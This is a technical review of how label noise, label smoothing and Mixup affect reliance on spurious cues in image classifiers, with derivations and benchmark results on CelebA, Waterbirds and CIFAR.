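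Xie and colleagues got lower error on ordinary test images. A small network's error on handwritten digits fell from 0.86% to 0.66%, and from 10.92% to 6.38% when it had only 600 training images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, error fell only from 43.1% to 42.8%, and they had also weakened another regulariser in that run. They interpreted the method as a way to get an ensemble with little compute. In their view, each batch comes from a different noisy copy of the dataset, so the final network roughly averages many networks trained on different copies. Fixed soft labels with the same average as the random ones gave almost no benefit, so the randomness itself seems to have mattered.

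None of this is direct evidence about shortcuts, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. The ensemble argument doesn't help much either, because every noisy copy contains the same backgrounds, correlated with the same labels. Averaging over the copies therefore gives the network no obvious reason to stop relying on the background.

### Noise on numbers and event times

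For a numerical target, the natural counterpart is to add a small random number. *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses the version that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every target at each step. Kim, Lukashonak and colleagues (2021), in *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization*, disturbed only a random share of the targets in each batch. They rescaled all targets to lie between 0 and 1 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, $\epsilon_i$ the noise on example $i$ (zero if undisturbed) and $L$ the mean squared error over $N$ examples, the gradient becomes

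$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} - \frac{2}{N}\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

The extra term from the noise averages to zero, so it changes each training step without pushing the weights in any consistent direction. In a second variant, the program adds noise only to targets that the network already predicts closely, on the theory that it is memorising those.

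Some form of target noise, alone or combined with another regulariser, gave the lowest error on each of the eight datasets. The first variant cut the error from 0.031 to 0.016 on bike-sharing data, but only from 0.146 to 0.144 on crime data. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test half of the data, so these figures are probably optimistic. They too were studying overfitting, and none of the eight datasets has a known spurious cue.

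Randomly shifting event times can work quite differently from adding noise to a numeric label. In *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding*, Aimoldin, Mussabayeva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how long a person took to press a button from two seconds of EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp). The window normally starts half a second after the stimulus, and a network can then do fairly well by learning how quickly a given person tends to respond, without finding the response in the signal. So the researchers varied the start at random between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the stimulus, and measured the target time from the new start.

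Error on shifted windows fell for all six training objectives. For the objective that penalised only the error in reaction time, it fell from 0.886 to 0.861 relative to the spread of the true times. A network that located the response perfectly would change its prediction by the full size of the shift. The network trained with this objective changed its prediction by about 58% of the shift, up from 54%, so it still relied substantially on the shortcut.

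In this experiment, the input shifts together with the target. Every label is still correct for its window, and the network can in principle detect the shift, so the method is closer to cropping a photograph than to adding label noise. *Towards Precise Action Spotting* (2025) instead reports training on sports videos with noise only in the event times. The predicted times did not strictly follow the noisy ones, but the method also lets the network's predictions influence which moment each label is assigned to. This study tests tolerance of bad labels and isn't evidence that noise removes a shortcut.

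### What independent noise cannot change

Suppose a label has two values and the program flips it with probability $\varepsilon$, without looking at the input. A cue that used to be right a fraction $a$ of the time now agrees with the label in a fraction

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

of examples. Every cue's advantage over guessing shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$. For a deterministic shortcut and a core feature that is right 95% of the time, the agreement in per cent is:

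| Labels flipped | Shortcut agrees | Core feature agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 10% | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| 20% | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 40% | 60 | 59 | 1 |

With two classes, random label noise narrows the gap in predictive accuracy between the two cues, but the shortcut remains more predictive until half the labels are wrong, at which point neither cue predicts the label. With $K$ classes, noise multiplies the gap by $1-\frac{K}{K-1}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of wrong labels, and the shortcut still remains more predictive until this factor reaches zero.

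Flipping labels also makes the best possible classifier less confident without changing its decisions. If the positive class has probability $p$ for some input, flipping changes that to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. For numerical targets and squared error, noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ raises the expected loss of every predictor by $\sigma^2$, so their ranking doesn't change.

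Noise doesn't give the core feature a head start either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with a core feature of size $\beta_c$ and a spurious cue of size $\beta_s$ that is right a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. In that model, the condition for the spurious cue to dominate is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

If both weights start at zero, the speeds at which they first grow are also proportional to the two sides of this inequality. Flipping labels multiplies both speeds by $1-2\varepsilon$, so their ratio doesn't change. For example, if a cue is three times as large as the core feature and right 95% of the time, its weight first grows 2.7 times as fast as the core feature's. With 20% flips, the relative speeds fall from 2.7 and 1 to 1.62 and 0.6.

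All of this assumes that each flip is independent of the input and of the other flips. Such noise doesn't change how the cues rank as predictors of the label, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. A change shared across a whole task is different, because a model may be able to infer it from context.

### How noise can still change training

Real training rarely reaches the minimum of the loss. On clean data that a model can classify perfectly, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights keep growing and the result depends on the path they take. Label noise can give the loss a minimum at finite weights.

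In the earlier two-cue example, the shortcut equals $3y$ and the core feature equals $y$, so both always match the true label. Every example changes the two weights in the same 3-to-1 ratio whatever its label, so flipping labels can't alter their ratio. But with 20% of labels flipped, the weights stop growing when a positive example scores $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, where the average loss is lowest. If the shortcut then reverses, that example's score becomes $-1.1$. The model is still wrong every time, but with 75% confidence instead of near certainty.

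If the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the core feature is always right, ordinary training leaves the shortcut's weight near 0.49, while the core feature's weight keeps growing, ever more slowly, and gradually exceeds it. With 20% of labels flipped, the average loss is lowest when the shortcut's weight is exactly zero and the core feature's is 1.39, so noise can help. But if the shortcut is always right and the core feature is right 95% of the time, the minimum gives the core feature a weight of zero. In this small model, training with noisy labels puts all the weight on whichever cue is always right.

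These effects come from the average loss, so label smoothing can reproduce them. Random flips also keep the weights changing after a network has fitted its training set. Ordinary gradients are then close to zero and training nearly stops, but fresh flips keep producing errors. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports an experiment that started with networks that had 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy. With labels flipped at a rate of 0.2, the networks moved to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and their test accuracy rose to the usual level or within 1% of it.

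Fresh flips also make it hard to memorise individual examples. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved this in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* for a small convolutional network. One part of each input carries a weak signal that gives the class, and the other is random noise that differs from example to example. Ordinary training drives the training loss towards zero by memorising the noise, and the test error stays at or above 24%. Flipping a fresh, small share of the labels at every step keeps the training loss high, but memorisation levels off while the network keeps learning the signal. The test error then becomes very small if the input has enough dimensions.

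There is a plausible link to shortcuts. A network that relies on the background will misclassify waterbirds on land unless it memorises them, which a large network can do. If memorising is difficult, the network has to learn what the birds look like to reduce the loss on those images. However, the theorem doesn't establish this, because its data contain only one useful feature. A shortcut also predicts the label in training, so it would count as signal in that setting and grow along with the core feature.

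Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, found that label noise has another effect in a simpler network. It first shrinks the weights, which moves the network from the "lazy" regime, where training hardly changes its internal features, to the "rich" regime, where it learns new ones. But the new features could be good at detecting a shortcut such as grass, so experiments are needed to find out whether label noise helps against a real shortcut.

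### Tests on faces and birds

In the main test, Seo and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for 50 passes through each dataset. In every batch they flipped a new 20% of the labels, or 10% for Waterbirds. At 20%, each image carries its correct label on about 40 of the 50 passes. For every method, including the baselines, they also resampled the data to even out the class sizes.

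Three labels came from CelebA (hair colour, pale skin and smiling), each with gender as the spurious cue. In FairFace, another set of face photographs, the label was age and the cue was race. In the last two rows of the table, the training and test faces also differed in a third attribute. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | With noise | Group DRO | Group DRO with noise |
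|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 53.2 (95.1) | 66.9 (93.8) | 77.6 (94.2) | 84.0 (93.5) |
| CelebA, pale skin | 59.6 (95.5) | 73.8 (94.7) | 84.6 (93.8) | 86.4 (94.2) |
| CelebA, smiling | 88.6 (92.5) | 88.7 (92.8) | 89.6 (92.2) | 90.1 (92.6) |
| Waterbirds | 52.3 (83.6) | 58.2 (83.1) | 72.4 (85.7) | 70.6 (84.7) |
| FairFace, age | 16.9 (52.1) | 18.6 (53.2) | 18.8 (51.5) | 16.8 (52.5) |
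| Hair colour, old to young faces | 43.5 (93.8) | 68.3 (93.9) | 68.1 (94.2) | 77.4 (93.9) |
| Hair colour, slim to chubby faces | 29.5 (98.1) | 54.5 (97.9) | 67.6 (96.5) | 64.2 (96.8) |

Adding label noise to ordinary training never lowered worst-group accuracy. For hair colour and pale skin, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points and lowered average accuracy by roughly one point. Smiling had little room for improvement because its worst group was already close to the average. The gains on Waterbirds and FairFace were small. Seo and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result partly to the dataset's small size.

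Adding noise to Group DRO improved four of the seven results and worsened three. The improvement on hair colour may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Seo and colleagues used much lighter weight decay on CelebA than Group DRO had needed in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Fresh noise, like strong weight decay, keeps the training loss above zero, so it may have partly made up for the lighter weight decay.

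On the hair-colour task, flipping more labels helped only up to a point. Worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with 10% of labels flipped, 66.9% with 20% and 60.6% with 40%, and most of the gain came from the first 10%.

Accuracy on blond men rose and average accuracy slipped, which could mean that the network relied less on gender or just that it called more faces blond. Seo and colleagues had already raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points by retraining only a network's last layer on class-balanced data, which left its features unchanged. They therefore also measured how much information the features $F$ carry about the cue $Z$ once the label $Y$ is known. This is the conditional mutual information $I(F;Z\mid Y)$, which they call Cobias.

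Noise reduced Cobias from 0.435 to 0.286 for hair colour, which suggests that the features did change. But a lower Cobias does not always mean that a network treats the worst group better, because features can carry less information about gender simply by carrying less information overall. At 40% noise, Cobias fell further, to 0.209, but worst-group accuracy had already dropped. On the smiling task, Cobias fell from 0.126 to 0.017 while worst-group accuracy did not change, and the difference between men and women in how often the network recognised a smile rose from 0.01 to 0.10.

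Seo and colleagues also trained a network with a direct penalty on Cobias, which requires gender or background labels. For hair colour, the penalty reached 67.4% in the worst group, hardly better than noise. On Waterbirds it reached 72.2%, against 58.2% for noise. Noise is attractive because it takes almost no effort to add, but it did not reliably match a method that uses cue labels.

### Flips that stay put

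The results depend on drawing new flips for each batch. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels once, before training, to imitate a badly labelled dataset. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO then collapsed:

| Labels flipped once | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 89.3 |
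| 10% | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 59.5 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 54.8 |

At 20%, Group DRO lost about 30 points on CelebA, where Seo and colleagues had seen it gain 6. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two experiments differ in more than the timing of the flips, but there is good reason to expect timing to matter. In Waterbirds, flipping 10% of the labels gives about 350 landbirds on land the label "waterbird", while only about 50 real waterbirds on land keep it. Fresh flips mislabel a different 350 each time, so the errors average out, whereas a network that fits a training set with fixed flips has to memorise the same 350. Fixed flips also mislead methods that search for minority examples by their high loss.

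### Does noise remove more information about the cue?

Seo and colleagues explained their results by arguing that a spurious correlation is more fragile under label noise than a causal one. The calculation above shows that independent flips weaken every cue's advantage by the same factor, so the argument needs some other support. They offered an information-theoretic version. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $\tilde Y$ for the noisy label, they considered the ratio

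$$R = \frac{I(Z;\tilde Y)}{I(Y;\tilde Y)},$$

which compares what the noisy label reveals about the cue with what it reveals about the true label. For hair colour and gender, $R$ was 0.187 without noise. They found that it fell at several noise levels, and for other correlated pairs of attributes, and took this as a sign that noise hurts the cue more than the task.

This doesn't hold in general. Take a balanced two-class label and a balanced cue that is right 75% of the time. Let $h(q)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $q$. Without noise, $R = 1-h(0.75) = 0.19$. With 20% flips, the cue agrees with the label 65% of the time, and

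$$R = \frac{1-h(0.65)}{1-h(0.8)} = \frac{0.066}{0.278} = 0.24.$$

In this symmetric case, the ratio rises for any imperfect cue, because information falls roughly with the square of a cue's advantage when the advantage is small, and more steeply when it is large. Noise therefore removes a larger share of the information about the true label.

Label noise can lower $R$ when one class is rare. Suppose that 15% of faces are blond, that men make up 6% of the blond faces and 48% of the others, and that the program flips 20% of the labels. $R$ then drops from 0.13 to 0.10. But if the two classes are first resampled to equal size, as Seo and colleagues did in training, the same flipping raises $R$ from 0.18 to 0.22. The sign of the effect depends on the class balance, so $R$ can't explain in general why noise would reduce reliance on a cue. The improvements measured on CelebA more likely come from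 the training process.

### Noisy labels first, clean labels afterwards

In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) flipped 10% of the labels, trained a network until it fitted the flipped labels too, and then continued training on the correct ones. They reasoned that a network needs a complicated decision boundary to fit wrong labels, and might keep some of that complexity afterwards instead of returning to the simplest rule.

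Pre-training with noisy labels worked to some extent on artificial data. The inputs had one simple cue and several banded ones, like those of Shah and colleagues, and every cue predicted the label perfectly. After ordinary training, shuffling the simple cue cut accuracy to 50.3%, so the network used nothing else. After noisy pre-training, shuffling the simple cue cut accuracy only to 64.2%, and shuffling the next cue now cut it from 100% to 91.6%. Different random label flips led to quite different decision boundaries, whereas ordinary training kept finding the same one.

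The Waterbirds results are less clearly an improvement. The networks were small, fully connected, and not pretrained on other images. The background matched the bird in every training image in one version of the data and in 95% of them in the other. The table gives accuracy on test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Background matches in training | Test images | Ordinary training | Noisy pre-training |
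|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Matching | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| 100% | Mismatched | 38.5 | 44.1 |
| 95% | Matching | 84.1 | 77.8 |
| 95% | Mismatched | 44.4 | 46.9 |

Half the test images are matching and half are mismatched, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. It fell slightly in both versions, from 61.9% to 61.1% and from 64.3% to 62.4%. The networks relied less on the background, but they didn't get better at recognising birds. About 78% of the test images in each half show landbirds, so a program that always answered "landbird" would beat every mismatched result in the table by more than 30 points.

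In Dominoes images, which show a digit above a coat or dress, the effect of noisy pre-training depended on how reliably the digit predicted the label. When the digit was always right, a network trained normally used it alone, and accuracy with shuffled digits was 52.5%. Noisy pre-training raised this only to 53.6%. It also lowered accuracy with shuffled clothing from 98.3% to 88.6%, so the clothing now affected some predictions, but the network still couldn't classify images accurately without the digit.

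Making the digit right only 95% of the time had a far larger effect. Ordinary training alone then shifted the model's reliance to the clothing, with 93.1% accuracy when the digits moved and 56.5% when the clothing did. Adding noisy pre-training cut the first figure to 81.2%, so it shifted some reliance back to the digit. A few counterexamples reduced reliance on the shortcut more than the noise did, and adding the noise partly reversed that reduction.

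Other pairings showed little benefit. When the harder half was a second handwritten digit, a 7 or a 9, and the easy digit always predicted the label, accuracy with the easy digit shuffled stayed between 50% and 53%. When the harder half was a photograph of a car or truck and the easy digit predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, noisy pre-training made the network depend slightly more on the digit.

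Vashisht and colleagues suggest that the network gets stuck in the complicated solution it needed to fit the wrong labels. If so, their method works by making the network memorise, whereas redrawing the label flips for every batch makes memorising harder. Evidence that one method works is therefore not evidence that the other does, even though both are called label noise.

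## Why label smoothing and Mixup can strengthen a shortcut

Label smoothing and Mixup are far more common than random label flips, and they usually improve accuracy on standard tests. But both reward a network for giving every example of a class the same output, which it can easily do by relying on a spurious cue that looks the same in every example. Chidambaram and Ge (2025) proved in *For Better or for Worse?* that linear models trained with either method come to rely on such a cue, and found the same behaviour on images with planted cues.

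### The two losses

Let $g_i(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to class $i$ for input $x$, and let there be $K$ classes. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log g_y(x)$, where $y$ is the label. Label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ spreads a share $\alpha$ of the target evenly over all the classes:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha)\log g_y(x) - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log g_i(x).$$

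With two classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 90%, and it rises if the network becomes more confident than that.

Mixup draws two training examples and a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then blends the inputs and the labels in the same proportion:

$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = -\lambda\log g_{y_1}(\tilde x) - (1-\lambda)\log g_{y_2}(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2.$$

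If $\lambda = 0.7$ and Mixup blends a photo of a waterbird with a photo of a landbird, the landbird appears faintly over the waterbird, and the network is trained to give "waterbird" a probability of 70%.

### Why a constant cue wins

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature equals $y in half of the examples and $3y$ in the other half, while a faint shortcut always equals $0.1y$, so both cues always indicate the right class. The model is linear, as in the earlier two-cue example. With a smoothing strength of 0.2, the loss on a positive example is lowest at a score of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. The table shows the best the model can do with each cue alone.

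| Cue used | Weight | Scores of positive examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 22 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 0.325 |
| Core feature | 1.02 | 1.02 and 3.06 | 0.381 |

A model that uses only the core feature has to score some examples too low and others too high, while the shortcut lets it give every example exactly the right score. If the model can use both cues, the average loss is lowest when the core feature's weight is zero, because any other weight would make the scores uneven. The model then gets every answer wrong when the shortcut reverses.

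Without smoothing, a higher score always lowers the loss, so the loss can approach zero even when scores are uneven. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution, which gives the core feature ten times the shortcut's weight. That model still classifies every example correctly when the shortcut reverses.

Mixup has a similar effect. Suppose the program blends a positive example whose core feature is 3 with a negative one whose core feature is $-1$, in equal parts. The blended core feature is 1, the same as in many unblended positive examples, but the target is 50% instead of 100%. The blended shortcut feature is $0.1(2\lambda-1)$ for any pair of a positive and a negative example, so it determines the target exactly.

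### What the theorems establish

Chidambaram and Ge divided the input dimensions into a low-variance part $L$ and a high-variance part $H$. They measured the variance of $yx$, the input multiplied by its label, so that both classes point the same way. They compared the weights $w_L$ and $w_H$ that a linear two-class model gives to the two parts.

Their result for weight decay assumes that $H$ separates the classes better, meaning that for every direction in $L$, some direction in $H$ gives a larger margin on every example. Under this assumption, at least half of the total squared weight falls on $H$, both with weight decay and in the maximum-margin solution.

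For label smoothing, they assumed instead that $L$ carries some information about the label on average and that $H$ varies by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Every solution that minimises the smoothed loss then satisfies

$$\lVert w_H\rVert < O(\lVert\Sigma_L\rVert),$$

where $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance of $yx$ within $L$. As the variation in $L$ shrinks to zero, so does the weight on $H$, even if $H$ separates the classes better. The result holds for any smoothing strength strictly between 0 and 1. It also holds for Mixup with any symmetric distribution of $\lambda$, unless $\lambda$ is always 0 or 1.

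The proof uses the fact that the smoothed loss is a convex function of the score, with its minimum at a finite score. By Jensen's inequality, if the scores vary, their average loss is higher than the loss at their average score, and the excess grows with the variance. A constant cue can give every example the score that minimizes this loss. Any weight on $H$ then makes the scores vary, which raises the loss. For Mixup, the proof applies the same reasoning separately to each value of $\lambda$ and each pair of classes.

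For other models, including deep networks, they proved only a lower bound:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(g) \;\ge\; \ell_{\min} + C\sum_{y}P(y)\,\operatorname{Var}\big(g(X)\mid Y=y\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. To approach the minimum, a network must give similar outputs to all examples of a class, but the bound says nothing about which cue it will use to do so. A network that recognises waterbirds reliably can give them all the same output without looking at the background. The risk is greatest when the core feature is hard to turn into a steady output and the shortcut is not.

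Mixup can even help a network learn more features. Chidambaram and Ge discuss earlier work in which each class has two features whose strengths vary in opposite directions, so that their sum is constant. Mixup provably led a network to learn both features, while ordinary training usually led it to learn only one. Mixup's effect depends on variation in the output, which using a second feature can sometimes reduce.

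### One pixel and faint backgrounds

To test the theory on photographs, Chidambaram and Ge took two classes from CIFAR-10 and two from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They standardised the pixel values and replaced the first number in each training image, which is one colour value of one pixel, with 0.1 times the label. They did not change the test images. They then trained logistic regression on the raw pixels, with 20 settings for each method. Smoothing strength ranged from 0 to 0.75, weight decay from 0 to 0.1, and the parameter that controls Mixup's blending from 0 to 8.

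Models trained with label smoothing or Mixup had high test error at every setting, while models trained with weight decay had much lower error at every nonzero setting. The weights confirmed that the models with smoothing or Mixup relied on the planted value.

The second test used handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits had its own faint background colour in training, and the researchers permuted the colours in the test set. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Label smoothing and Mixup again failed at every setting, and weight decay again did much better.

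Weight decay succeeded because the planted cues were faint. To get a score of 2.2 from a value of 0.1, a model needs a weight of 22, and the weight decay penalty grows with the square of the weight. Chidambaram and Ge state that weight decay succeeds on the digits only if the backgrounds are faint, while smoothing and Mixup would fail with brighter backgrounds too. With a shortcut of $3y$ instead of $0.1y$, the maximum-margin solution fails when the shortcut reverses, as in the earlier two-cue example. Many real shortcuts, such as a field of grass, aren't faint, and on CelebA even strong weight decay didn't help ordinary training in the worst group.

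Two details of the CIFAR test also limit what it shows. First, ordinary training without weight decay failed too, which the researchers attribute to their optimiser, Adam, and to stopping before the model reached the maximum-margin solution. The test therefore shows that smoothing and Mixup didn't prevent the shortcut, but the evidence that they strengthen it comes mainly from the theorems. Second, adding weight decay to smoothing or Mixup didn't help, but the amount was only about a tenth of the smallest positive setting in the weight-decay runs, so a larger amount might have helped.

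The same preference for low variance may be useful when the features that vary least are also the right ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, label smoothing cut the error of a ResNet-18 from 8.40% to 7.96%, and Mixup cut it to 5.90%. The variance of the network's internal features within each class fell from 198 to 33 with smoothing and to 18 with Mixup. The pattern did not hold in the much deeper ResNet-101, where smoothing left the error almost unchanged and the average variance rose from 491 to 2,280, with large differences between runs.

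### Random flips are label smoothing on average

Random label flips and label smoothing have the same expected loss. Suppose the program flips a label with probability $\rho$ and chooses evenly among the $K-1$ wrong classes. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-(1-\rho)\log g_y(x) - \frac{\rho}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne y}\log g_i(x).$$

Label smoothing gives each wrong class a weight of $\alpha/K$. The two losses are therefore identical when

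$$\alpha = \frac{\rho K}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, flipping 20% of the labels matches a smoothing strength of 0.4, and flipping 5% matches the common strength of 0.1. Under DisturbLabel's rule, the noise rate equals the smoothing strength.

Fresh flips, like smoothing, therefore favor cues that never vary within a class. In the CIFAR test, smoothing failed at strengths close to 0.4, yet flipping 20% of the labels raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 14 points. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

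**Minority examples.** The planted cues had no exceptions, but both hair-colour classes in CelebA include men and women. The smoothed loss would penalise a network that relied on gender, because its outputs for dark-haired men and women would be very different. The mechanism that favours a constant pixel could therefore discourage reliance on gender. This also fits the small model in the previous section, where noise removed a shortcut that was right 95% of the time but kept one that was always right. This is probably the best explanation, and if it is right, label smoothing should also help on CelebA. Seo and colleagues' main results compare flips with ordinary training and Group DRO but not with smoothing, so they don't test this.

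**Class imbalance.** Seo and colleagues balanced the classes, so the network saw each blond face nearly six times as often as each dark-haired one. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that class balancing alone can be surprisingly effective at raising worst-group accuracy. Balancing alone can't explain the gain from label noise, because the baseline was balanced too. But a large network may memorise the repeated blond faces and still classify too few new faces as blond, and flipping labels afresh during training makes memorising harder.

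The scores give this some support. With noise, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies rose from 84.1% to 87.8%, while average accuracy fell by 1.3 points. If accuracy fell equally for dark-haired men and women, it must have risen by 6 or 7 points for blond women. In that case, the network would have been calling more faces of both genders blond, which is different from ignoring gender. Testing this would require runs with and without class balancing.

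The CelebA network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it probably already had features that respond consistently to hair colour. The models in the planted-cue tests had to learn features from raw pixels, where the shape of an aeroplane or a digit varies a great deal. Pretraining may have made the core feature consistent enough to compete with the shortcut, but neither paper tested this by varying the starting weights.

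Label smoothing and random label flips have the same average gradient, but flips add noise to it. When a network gives the labelled class 80% probability, smoothing at strength 0.4 stops pushing its output either way. With 20% flips, the same example pushes the score up by 0.2 units on four steps out of five and down by 0.8 on the other. Fixed soft labels failed to match *DisturbLabel*, which is some evidence that the noise matters. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* also proves that the noise acts as an extra penalty on the weights.

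But that penalty needn't favour the core feature. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained with noisy labels were about 1.5% more accurate than networks trained without them, and stayed more accurate after pruning, which removes some of the weights. This suggests that noise favours sparse solutions, and a rule that uses a single pixel is about as sparse as possible. None of these experiments tested a known shortcut. Training the same network on CelebA twice, once with 20% of the labels flipped and once with label smoothing at 0.4, would isolate the effect of randomness.

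### Fixed wrong labels make the core feature less attractive

A large network can memorise fixed label flips. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) proved, for linear models with far more dimensions than examples, that this memorisation can push ordinary training towards a shortcut. In these models, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. A classifier that uses a simple shortcut needs smaller weights before it memorises anything, but it usually has more exceptions to memorise, and memorising them requires larger weights.

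Suppose the cue matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorise the $\eta n$ wrong labels. One that uses the shortcut must memorise every example where the cue disagrees with the recorded label. The difference is

$$n\big[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\big] - \eta n = n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

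Wrong labels therefore shrink the core feature's advantage. The theorem says that the shortcut solution is likely to have the smaller weights once its initial saving exceeds this difference multiplied by the cost of memorising one example. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, the expected numbers are:

| Labels flipped | Exceptions to the core feature | Exceptions to the background | Correctly labelled minority examples among the latter |
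|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 10% | 480 | 672 | 216 |
| 20% | 959 | 1,103 | 192 |
| 30% | 1,439 | 1,535 | 168 |

At 30% noise, using the core feature leaves the network with only 96 fewer exceptions than using the shortcut, compared with 240 fewer on clean data. When Qiao and Low added noise in simulations, error rose much more on minority examples than on majority examples, and Mixup did not protect against this.

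The effect was much less clear on real data. Qiao and Low argued that some methods designed for changing conditions, including Group DRO, resist label noise, but they found no clear evidence that these methods beat ordinary training on real benchmarks with noisy labels. They suspect that this kind of failure is milder in practice. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, Group DRO collapsed under fixed flips, which also suggests that its resistance is limited.

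Under some conditions, memorising wrong labels does no harm. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) analyses a linear model trained with a loss that multiplies each example's score by a factor $\Delta_g$ for its group. When this factor is proportional to the group's size, the model must give minority examples higher scores, about 19 times as high if the majority is 19 times as large.

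The worst-group error can provably become very small even with corrupted labels and extreme imbalance. The main proof requires group labels for training, a core feature at least as strong as the spurious one, and more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that means more than 23 million dimensions.

### High loss also picks out mislabelled examples

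Several methods look for minority examples without using group labels. They train a network once and collect the examples it gets wrong. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, repeats those examples many times in the training set and then trains a second network. These methods assume that the first network fails mainly on examples where the shortcut fails.

The method fails when labels are noisy because most of the errors it repeats are then mislabelled examples, as the last two columns of the Waterbirds table show. If the first network classifies only by background, all 240 of its errors on clean data are minority examples. With 10% of labels flipped, only 216 of its 672 errors (32%) are correctly labelled minority examples. With 30% flipped, the share is 11%.

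*Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) proposed selecting examples on which the first network is unsure, as measured by the entropy of its output. This entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label. If someone has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, the network will confidently answer "landbird". The loss is high but the entropy is low, so the method leaves the example out. A waterbird on land has conflicting cues and should get a less certain answer.

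They proved that, for a linear model with many independent two-valued features and any flip rate below one half, the most uncertain examples are mostly those in which the usual cues point the wrong way. Wrong labels are also no more common among the uncertain examples than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among high-loss examples.

A real network can undermine this by memorising the wrong labels or by being overconfident. In their method, END, Oh and colleagues therefore trained the first network with a loss that limits the influence of any one example and a penalty on confident outputs, and averaged its predictions from several points in training. They then repeated the uncertain examples and trained a second network in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, minority examples made up to 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the training data.

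The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with labels flipped once before training.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
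| CelebA | END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds with 30% noise was 10.7%, which is worse than guessing, so the second network had mostly learned to give the opposite of the right answer. The results of ordinary training changed little on CelebA, which fits Qiao and Low's suspicion that fixed noise harms ordinary training less in practice than in theory.

Someone who flips labels on purpose can avoid this problem by using the original labels to calculate the loss when looking for minority examples. The problem mainly affects datasets that already contain unknown errors.

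### Weighting examples by optimal transport

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares the training data with a reference set instead of using loss or uncertainty. It builds the reference set mostly or entirely from the minority examples in a small validation set with correct class and group labels. It then compares the two sets using optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. POTER measures the distance between two images as the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and it never matches images with different recorded classes.

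The calculation gives each training example a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. An example that resembles the reference set has a low $f_i$. POTER then weights each example in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$ and trains one network with these weights. A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.

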